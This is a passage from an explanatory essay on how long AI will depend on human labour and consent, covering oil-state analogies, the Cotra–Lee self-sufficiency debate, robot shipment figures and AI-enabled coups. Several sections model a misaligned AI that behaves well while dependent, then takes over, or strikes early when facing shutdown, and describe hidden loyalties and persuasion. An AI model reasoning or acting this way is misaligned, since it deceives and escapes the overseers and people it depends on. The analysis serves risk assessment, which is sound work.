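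Oil states also sell to countries full of workers and consumers, but if AI replaced workers everywhere, most people would have little to spend. Drago and Laine reply that the owners of land, energy and robots could trade with one another and pursue their own projects, such as colonizing Mars. Such an economy is possible, but it would look very different from Oman's.

Other differences make AI look worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and it takes people to pump and guard it. AI might eventually need no people to run or guard it. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI use now, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. However, it overstates the resource curse by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of the last two.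 An early tax makes sense, but it would also give governments the income that Drago and Laine worry about.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series* objects that the essays' scenario seems to assume AI will stop improving once it can do every job but before it becomes dangerous. That is a fair objection to any argument in which human owners stay in charge. If AI keeps improving, people also need to know what use an AI would have for them.

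### Why an AI might always have a better option

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people would soon have no use for them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." They argue that people would slow such an AI down when it built a power plant or designed an experiment.

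Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples from narrower tasks. A person and a computer playing chess as a team beat a person playing alone, but lose to the computer alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI alone. Some people reply that an AI would value human advice because people think differently, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could design other minds that differed more from one another and used less energy.

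These examples show that people can make an AI perform worse by working with it, but their separate work could still be valuable. A grandmaster who makes a chess computer play worse could still repair its power supply, and comparative advantage might make him worth paying to do so.

The argument that human leverage runs out is stronger where an AI could take people's land and energy and put them to better use. As it learned to build better machines, those uses would become more valuable, while people's need for food would stay the same. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, but the land that fed them had more valuable uses, and their numbers fell dramatically. Many of the horses that remain are kept because people enjoy having them.

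Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right about an AI that could build anything people can do, cared nothing about them and had no reason to fear them. But their argument doesn't establish when such an AI would exist. A company can know that a better machine is theoretically possible and still need its staff for decades. While AI still needs people, they could use their leverage to obtain protections that don't depend on their labor, though it is uncertain whether an AI would keep to those arrangements once it no longer needed them.

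### Cooperating until the need is gone

An AI that needs people has a reason to treat them well now and also a reason to stop needing them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, provides a simple model that can show how the two fit together. An AI earns r in each period that it runs. People shut it down with probability p per period, and γ measures its patience, like δ in Thompson's model. If it cooperates forever, its expected value is

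r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it instead takes control immediately, it pays a cost C but never has to worry about shutdown again, which is worth

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With r at 1, γ at 0.99 and p at 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 to the AI and a takeover is worth 99 minus C. The AI therefore cooperates only if C, its loss from a takeover, is more than about 49.

Saklakov's AI earns as much after a takeover as before, so it doesn't need people. If it would instead keep only half its income without them, and a takeover cost 10, it should cooperate. But suppose it also knows that in ten periods its machines will be good enough for it to keep 90%.

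| What the AI does | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Takes over now, keeping half its income | 39.5 |
| Cooperates forever | 50.3 |
| Cooperates for ten periods, then takes over | 73.9 |

In Saklakov's model, waiting never helps the AI, because nothing changes with time. Once dependence declines, waiting becomes its best plan, and for ten periods the AI behaves exactly like one that will never take over.

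Its good behavior in those periods is therefore weak evidence about what it will do later. Suppose we think an AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a well-intentioned AI always behaves well. If a misaligned AI that needs us behaves well 90% of the time, seeing good behavior lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 18%. If the misaligned AI didn't need us and behaved well only 10% of the time, the same observation would lower that chance to about 2%.

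In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (2026), Rohan Subramani says he is about 90% confident that current AIs, on the vast majority of inputs, try to do a reasonable balance of what their developers and users intend. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asks in response whether that would also be true of human slaves. Even complete obedience from a slave is weak evidence of what he would do if he were free.

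An important limitation of the model is its assumption that takeovers always succeed. If a failed attempt still meant a loss of 10 and left the AI with nothing, then even after the ten periods it would attack only if it put its chance of success above about 68%. Fear of failure could therefore still restrain the AI after it no longer needed humans. An AI may also be too clumsy to hide its aims, in which case its good behavior is stronger evidence of good aims than the calculation suggests.

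Current evidence gives the pessimists some support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment in July 2026. The three reviewers, from the evaluation group METR, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They relied solely on Anthropic's own report and described their review as fairly lightweight.

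Limited ability and dependence on people are separate constraints, since a model might depend on nobody and still be too weak to do much harm. But they are likely to end at around the same time, because an AI that could run its own supply chain would be more dangerous and less dependent.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models are quickly getting better at skills used in AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. Such research happens mostly on computers, so the findings are weak evidence about AI's abilities in factories and mines. But METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

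### People's growing reliance on AI

People can lose leverage even while AI depends on them as much as ever. Suppose an AI company would lose 90 if people stopped working for it and buying from it, and people would lose 40 without its AI. Refusing a bad offer would then hurt people less than it would hurt the company. If they come to rely on the AI so heavily that they would lose 200 without it, the company would still lose 90, but a boycott would hurt people more than twice as much as it would hurt the company. Mutual dependence would have risen from 130 to 290, while people's bargaining position would have weakened.

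Suppose a hospital lets AI read its scans. At first its radiologists can take over if the AI company raises its prices. Fifteen years later, many have retired and few young doctors have trained to replace them, so the hospital has to pay. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to start declining even before AI can do the work, because people are reluctant to spend years learning a skill that may soon be worthless.

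In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) worries more about this kind of change than about a rebellion. He thinks today's AI agents are too unreliable to seize power, and that most ways of making them reliable involve rebuilding human work around them. Waymo's driverless taxis began in suburban Phoenix, where the weather was sunny and new roads followed a grid. A company might similarly rearrange an office so that AI rarely encounters anything unexpected. This would make the AI more useful, but people could then find it much harder to take the work back.

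People may give up judgment as well as work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win by being faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

None of this automatically makes people powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules, and argues that disempowerment is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain influence. A hospital could keep enough radiologists in practice to manage without AI. But each hospital saves money by leaving this to others, so preserving the option would probably take a law or a professional rule.

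### Ownership, votes and law

The main reply to the pessimists is that people don't need to be useful to have rights. Retired people keep their homes and their votes, and men in Britain and the United States kept the vote after conscription ended. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new legal form for businesses run by AI, accepts that automation could put people out of work but expects them to "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." They could tax the profits from automation and give the money to those who had lost work. Such taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, because an AI may not value leisure and so would have no reason to work less when taxed.

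Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocrats started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This example shows that owners can lose influence as others overtake them, but not that their property will be taken. Many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, and if people owned shares in the AI companies, their wealth could grow as fast as the economy.

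Competition between countries is a more serious problem. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist incentives for a long time. But they argue that a country which spends heavily on people it doesn't need may fall behind one that doesn't. They give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite came to dominate. Power spread more widely once iron could arm whole armies. On this view, governments became kinder partly because rich, educated and free populations made countries stronger, and AI could end that link.

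Great wealth would ease the pressure, because even a small share of a huge economy could support everyone comfortably. Drago and Laine reply that greed and rivalry have no natural limit. They are right, but a country far richer than its neighbors can afford a lot of waste, and welfare for people who no longer work might cost very little relative to its wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule reduces income, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind others. So votes and laws could protect people for quite a while, especially if countries act together, but the pessimists are right that someone will usually have a reason to weaken these protections.

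### What employment can reveal

Steady hiring would be a poor test of the pessimists' long-run prediction, though it would suggest that employers do not yet need people much less. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. Healthy employment today would be equally consistent with that path and with one where wages never collapse.

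Having a job doesn't necessarily mean having leverage, either. An employer who learns that AI could do most of a worker's job may keep her on, but he has less reason to give her a raise or worry about a strike. The most he will pay to keep her can fall long before he lets her go, as with the chief who finds a tolerable replacement for his follower. A loss of leverage may therefore show up in wages and strike gains before it shows up in employment.

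## How long AI will need human labor and infrastructure

An AI system that takes over a programmer's job still runs on computers that people build, power and repair. People could therefore lose most office jobs and still keep some leverage over AI as long as it needs miners, power plant workers and chip engineers. Forecasters disagree by decades about how long that will be.

### What keeps an AI system running

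AI models run on specialized chips in data centers. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) estimates that the world produces the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia Blackwell chips a year. Such chips draw 700 to 1,000 watts each. Nearly all of this power becomes heat, so a data center needs cooling as well as electricity, and technicians to maintain both systems. At 1,000 watts each, a year's output of chips would use about 0.15% of the world's electricity, not counting cooling.

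AI could run on a small part of today's grid, but people have to keep that part working. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people run the power plants, that many parts of the system can break, and that someone has to make the replacements.

The chips wear out too, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes the long supply chain behind them. Large American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of them, and factories called fabs make them. Other firms supply the memory, the machines inside the fabs, and the equipment that turns chips into a working data center. The chain also includes the mines that produce high-purity quartz, the plants that turn it into silicon wafers, and the ships and trucks that connect all these places.

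Machines already do much of this work. Factories of all kinds had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). But a robot arm stops when nobody brings it parts or replaces a worn motor. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still reduce its output to zero. By that standard, every physical step in making and running AI needs people in 2026.

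### When AI could manage without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters because people kept arguing about whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. Her test is whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the grid and the data centers, and eventually mine quartz, make chips and build power plants. At first they could fit more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but she expects those gains to run out.

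The test depends on what people have let AI do as well as on what it can do. An AI might be able to run a power plant with robots, but if people still did the work and then all died, it might not build the robots in time. Cotra thinks companies that make AI and chips would automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to. She forecasts that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

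Dependence can also fall gradually, as *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues about machines that might one day build their own industry in space. Later in 2026, Cotra proposed three thresholds for measuring this decline. A sector reaches adequacy when machines could produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it down more than losing the people, and supremacy when it would produce more without people than with them. The table illustrates these thresholds with invented figures for a sector that produces 100 when people and AI work together.

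| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 25 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

At adequacy, an AI would at first lose 95% of its output rather than all of it if people stopped work, but the loss would be temporary. If it could double the remaining 5% every year, it would recover fully in less than five years, and a patient AI might accept that delay. At supremacy, Cotra thinks people would not be worth the cost of their food or the trouble of dealing with them, so comparative advantage would no longer guarantee them work.

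Cotra applies the scale separately to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in research but would not have been totally shocked if it had. She expected it to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She expected production to follow as companies built enough machines for AI to operate.

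AI would probably rely heavily on human physical labor at first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, while AI could design the robots and manage the workers. Cotra told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that AI will probably beat the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s, and that it might then take a year or a few years to build the robots, run the chip factories and gather the raw materials. If so, people would have the most bargaining power while they were building the robots that would replace them.

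### Cotra and Lee on hands, repair and know-how

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks self-sufficient AI will take much longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee discuss why their forecasts are so far apart. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen.

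Lee's main reason is experience. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Driverless taxis have taken a similar course. He says that Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

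Lee doubts that robots can match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A robot can dance fairly easily but struggles to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance by fitting bigger knobs. Poor hands alone are therefore unlikely to delay AI's self-sufficiency for decades.

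Repair is a stronger objection. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Suppose a robot works for seven days between breakdowns. If each repair takes two days of robot labor, including the work of making the parts, robots will spend about 29% of their working time repairing one another. If each repair takes seven days, they will have no time for anything else. So robots could be good at their jobs and still be unable to keep themselves running.

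Lee also points to know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these tasks because it is profitable, and that a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

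Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable it would be to automate the remaining work in chip factories, or fabs. Lee thinks fabs have already automated most of their routine work and need people mainly when something goes wrong, so replacing those people might save little more than their wages. Cotra expects demand for AI chips to exceed what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so companies would pay a lot for anything that helps them build more fabs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, adds that a shortage of trained workers already makes it hard to build fabs in America.

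Unwritten knowledge protects people better against a sudden break with AI than a gradual one, because an AI that works beside engineers for ten years can learn much of what they know. Engineers who realize this have a reason to keep some of their knowledge to themselves, but their employer has an equally good reason to record everything they do.

Scale is the hardest part to judge. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra asks whether we should simply extend the trend once good robots exist and production is doubling every year. Lee agrees that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he doesn't think it has begun for robots that are good enough and easy to repair.

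Robot statistics can't settle one part of the argument, because Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some such technology, but he thinks developing it could take decades.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra would follow the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots and how much work machines have taken over at companies like TSMC. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for a few years, she would expect robots to take longer to replace human labor. Lee would look at the cost of humanoid robots and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. But he would not count a boom in specialized machines, because he expects these to do 95–99% of a job and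 leave the rest to a person.

### Robots in late 2026

The rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots counts against Lee's argument. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. The year's total passed 38,000 in the third quarter, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

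However, few of these robots do the kind of work that keeps AI running. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, roughly 4,000 robots in total. By comparison, factories installed more than 600,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025. Growth in the third quarter came mostly from theme parks, shops and public venues.

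Other counts classify the robots differently. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports about 19,100 shipments for the same six months, with over 70% going to industrial and commercial uses, a category broad enough to include shops. But Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot maker LinkerBot, who thinks that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but at most a few thousand were working.

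The same article reports that Agility Robotics, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, sold no robots in the first half of that year and had revenue of $174,362. It has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots to be shipped in 2027, but the buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer would be.

Earlier forecasts of humanoid robot installations may prove more accurate about the number of robots than about their uses. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, which now looks likely. It also forecast that logistics, manufacturing and car making would take 72% of the robots installed in 2027, about four times the share that factories and warehouses took in the first half of 2026.

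IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030. That implies growth of about 80% a year from the just over 50,000 that Counterpoint expects in 2026. The table shows what different growth rates would mean if they lasted until 2036, when Cotra's ten years end.

| Growth per year | Robots shipped in 2036 | Total shipped, 2026–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million | 8.6 million |
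| 80% | 18 million | 40 million |
| 100% | 51 million | 102 million |

Growth of 80% or 100% a year would provide tens of millions of robot bodies or more by Cotra's date, though many of the older ones would have broken down by then. Such growth would be hard to sustain for ten years. Installations of ordinary factory robots rose by 11% in 2025, and the International Federation of Robotics expects slower growth up to 2029. Cotra's forecast is still possible given these figures, but they provide almost no information about repair, where Lee's case is strongest.

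### AI's share of AI research

AI does much more of the work in research that improves AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects what the leading companies have disclosed. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90% of the code, and the share of research and development work that it leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In OpenAI's research organization, AI agents work 5.7 workdays for every human workday, although a day of an agent's running time may produce more or less than a person's day.

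People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was choosing the direction. People check very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them.

Anthropic reports that its AI agents spend around 80% of their sessions waiting for a person to respond. This gives the staff leverage, because work stops without them, but it also gives the company a strong reason to remove them. Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect that between 2027 and 2028, AI will be developing its own successors without human involvement. That would be about when Cotra forecasts for research, or earlier.

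The ability to do its own research doesn't enable an AI to repair a power line. Fast progress in research supports Cotra's forecast for production only if robotics mainly lacks intelligence, as she believes. If the main obstacles are worn motors and slow factory construction, as Lee thinks, AI could run all of its own research and still need tens of millions of people.

### Fewer workers, each easier to control

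Cotra wants someone to count how many people AI depends on and to track the number as it falls. She argues that once the number is down to thousands or hundreds, an AI could get by with a small number of coerced or willing people.

If AI needs ten million workers, no single worker has much leverage, and a general strike would be devastating but very hard to organize. If it needs only a thousand, and each understands a step that nobody else does, one person's refusal could stop production, and all of them could quickly agree to strike.

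But a thousand people are far easier to guard or bribe than ten million. Paying ten million workers a million dollars each would cost $10 trillion, while paying a thousand would cost $1 billion. Those thousand might accept a deal that made them rich but was terrible for everyone else, much as village leaders in eastern Europe accepted privileges from the lords who were forcing their neighbors into serfdom. The people the AI no longer needed could not constrain it by refusing to work.

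The remaining workers may not be hard to replace either. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which AI has all the expertise, directs people through earpieces, and sees what they see through head-mounted cameras. Lee thinks this could be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Almost any healthy adult there could replace a worker who refused. The cameras would also remove much of the protection workers get from doing things an overseer can't check.

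Lee thinks that as long as an AI needs human workers at all, it will need more than a few thousand. He argues that the work is spread around the world, from Chilean mines to crawl spaces where somebody has to connect cables, and that even if robots do 99% of a job, a person has to be there for the rest. If he is right, an AI would have to control millions of scattered people, which is harder than controlling a thousand in one place. But Russian lords controlled millions of serfs with much simpler surveillance.

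### Acting before becoming self-sufficient

In a 2023 post, AI Impacts argued that an AI which killed everyone would probably destroy itself. The post was a response to Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of a conflict so one-sided that everybody on Earth falls dead within the same second. With nobody left to run the grid or make chips, the AI would eventually stop working too. It might learn to do this work itself, but unless it had practiced first, its survival would depend on untested skills. People would also notice an AI practicing chip manufacturing much more easily than they would notice it hiding its goals.

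One commenter replied that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it never seriously tries to solve them from the AI's point of view. The lifetime of chips is a good example. AI Impacts says they last about five to seven years, but they don't all fail at once, so the deadline is less tight than it sounds. If a sixth of the working chips fail each year, the number left shrinks gradually.

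| Years without new chips | Share still working |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 3% |

After six years a third of the chips would still work, and if the AI had tripled the efficiency of its software by then, it could run as many copies as at the start. It might not need that many. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers alone could do the work of about 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's models. A third of those computers could still do the work of almost 7 million. The AI would run short of working robots and reliable electricity long before it ran short of researchers.

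An AI could turn on people before it is self-sufficient if it is confident enough that it could become so in time. How confident it must be depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it sees an 80% chance of defeating people and a 50% chance of then rebuilding what it needs, which gives it a 40% chance of doing both. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of lasting until it no longer needs anyone, it does better to wait. If it expects people to retrain or replace it soon, and so puts its chance of lasting that long at only 30%, it does better to act now. Needing people restrains an AI less when it has little to lose, so a threat to shut it down works best if an attack is also unlikely to succeed.

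The argument that AI systems would destroy themselves by killing the people they depend on also applies only to killing everyone. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. They would then have the same reason to keep their workers from leaving as a lord whose land was worthless without peasants.

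A RAND Corporation study of how AI might cause human extinction also found that the AI would need to keep operating without human support. Some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would have to go on hunting them after society had collapsed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team started from the hypothesis that no scenario could be shown conclusively to threaten extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and found that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would also need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing.

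This is a lower bar than Cotra's, since the AI would have to outlast humanity but not multiply forever. It also applies only to extinction. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Such a disease would ruin an AI that needed tens of millions of workers, but an AI that needed a few thousand could look for them among the survivors.

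## Whether power built on AI needs human consent

Anyone who wants to force millions of people to work needs guards, and guards can refuse. For this reason, a long tradition in political thought holds that even cruel rulers depend on consent. Rulers may no longer need that consent if AI systems can do the guarding.

### Why rulers depend on obedience

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how one man could dominate a million. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and the rest of his power comes from people who lend him theirs. La Boétie thought the tyrant would fall if they stopped serving him. But he also saw that they rarely stop, because many of them would lose something if the tyrant fell. Five or six people near the tyrant share his profits, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand under those.

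Hume made a similar argument in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He thought rulers have nothing to support them but opinion, because the governed always outnumber them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, but he still had to win over his soldiers. On this view, a ruler can do without most people's consent but needs the consent of those who carry the weapons.

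The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a strategy in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), which lists 198 methods of protest and refusal. He argued that people obey out of habit, fear, self-interest or a belief that they ought to, and that a government loses its power when enough clerks, soldiers and railway workers stop obeying. Refusal works best where the ruler needs the people who refuse. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung pointed out that some rulers would be glad to see an oppressed group leave. Such a group has to win over people the ruler does need.

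Ruling costs less when people think the government is legitimate, because fewer of them need watching. Suppose a country has a million people, and one officer can control 20 who refuse to obey. The government needs 500 officers if 1% refuse and 25,000 if half do. Suppose AI surveillance and drones could then do an officer's job at a hundredth of the cost. Controlling half the population would cost as much as 250 officers, half what it cost to control 1% before. The government would have much less reason to care whether people thought it legitimate.

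### How often refusal brings down a government

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, provides the best-known evidence on mass refusal. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan think size is the main reason, since far more people will join a boycott than a guerrilla army. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one.

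A large crowd is also likely to include soldiers' friends and relatives, and campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers changed sides. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army turned against the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. Civilians surrounded the rebels' camps to protect them, and troops sent to attack would not fire on the crowd. Marcos fled within days. He had lost soldiers he needed, and those soldiers had become a danger to him, so his fall is evidence for both the need view and the fear view.

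A ruler who has a substitute for local soldiers can survive mass protests, as Bahrain's monarchy did in 2011. An unusually large share of the population joined the protests. Most of the protesters were Shia Muslims, while the security forces were largely Sunni and included many recruits from abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces to help the monarchy.

Critics argue that Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison overstates how well nonviolence works. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first week may never grow large enough to enter the data, and people may choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak. Many of the campaigns classed as nonviolent also involved riots. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018) that such unarmed violence often accompanied moves toward democracy. The evidence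 therefore supports mass refusal better than it supports strict nonviolence.

Refusal has also become less effective, even though rulers have still needed human soldiers and police. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent revolutions succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time after 2010, when violent ones succeeded 8% of the time. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to smaller campaigns, too much reliance on street marches instead of strikes, and governments that have learned how to divide movements.

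### Soldiers and officials that cannot refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the same premise as La Boétie, that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers. This reliance spreads power through society. The researchers argue that AI systems more capable than human experts could end it, letting a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

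They describe three ways this could happen. A president could insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and a rushed design might leave it unclear whether his orders or the law came first. The head of an AI company could have AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, which the army might later use. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political takeover. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter might not need to control the whole army.

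AI soldiers would also remove the protection that comes from a plotter needing several people to agree. Suppose he needs ten commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with him. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten agree is only 35%, and any of them might report him. If ten robot battalions run copies of one model, they will probably all respond the same way, so his chance is closer to 90%.

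A ruler who took power like this could also use AI workers to break strikes. He could then replace the human supporters who helped him, so even La Boétie's six thousand would lose their power over him.

Forethought proposes safeguards against each route.

| Route to a coup | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to a leader | Train AI to follow the law, and divide command of military AI among several officials |
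| AI systems with a hidden loyalty | Have independent auditors examine models and their training data, and build military systems with AI from several developers |
| A few people with exclusive access | Share capabilities with legislators, auditors and others, and disclose how companies use their computing power |

One objection is that armies will be too careful to deploy robots that could overthrow the state. Forethought also expects caution, but thinks war or competition with other countries could overcome it. Another objection is that an AI soldier could be a better safeguard than a human one, because developers could train it never to take part in a coup. The researchers would welcome such training, but think the rule would be hard to specify because officials may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. Commanders also may not want a weapon that can overrule them.

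A leader determined to seize power could also remove the safeguards first. Forethought replies that removing some of them requires other people's agreement, and that many leaders would try a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. This seems right for opportunists, but the safeguards offer less protection against someone who has been planning for years.

### People who own AI and AI acting for itself

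Consent matters differently to a person who rules through AI than to an AI that rules for itself. A company's owner controls its data centers because courts, police and employees treat them as his. If they stopped, someone else could take over the buildings or cut off the electricity. The owner therefore depends on legitimacy for nearly everything he has until he commands enough loyal machines to hold his property by force.

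The law doesn't recognize an AI acting for itself as an owner, so it needs people to sign contracts, hold its money and keep its computers running. If people accepted its right to do these things itself, as Salib and Goldstein propose, it could do openly what it would otherwise have to do by deception. A self-sufficient AI would gain much less from acceptance, mainly not having to fight people who resisted.

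AI systems could also rely on a human ruler's legitimacy to gain power. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share his goals. The coup could succeed until the systems took power themselves. Before then, people would have obeyed a familiar leader while refusing might still have worked.

AI might persuade people to consent to power when they have no good reason to. Forethought imagines a head of state who uses exclusive access to advanced AI to win landslide elections and shape public opinion until he can dissolve the legislature. A coup plotter might need to persuade far fewer people. Coups often succeed because officers believe everyone else has already accepted them, so an AI adviser that gave every officer this false impression could be enough.

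AI can already change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that extra training and better instructions made the models considerably more persuasive, but also less accurate. Changing someone's view of a policy in a short conversation is much easier than getting them to accept a dictator, especially if their own AI system argues against it. If persuasion works, people can still refuse but no longer want to. The danger is greatest when one side has much better AI than its opponents.

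### What people have won by refusing

People have already withheld their consent to gain leverage over AI, mostly for local or limited aims. The research group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in projects that local opposition helped block or delay between late March and June 2025, though most of that sum was for projects that were only delayed. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data center called Project Blue, which residents feared would use too much water. The developer kept the site outside the city limits, switched to a cooling system that needs much less water, and won approval for its electricity supply in December. Residents got a better project, but they could not stop it while another authority was willing to approve it.

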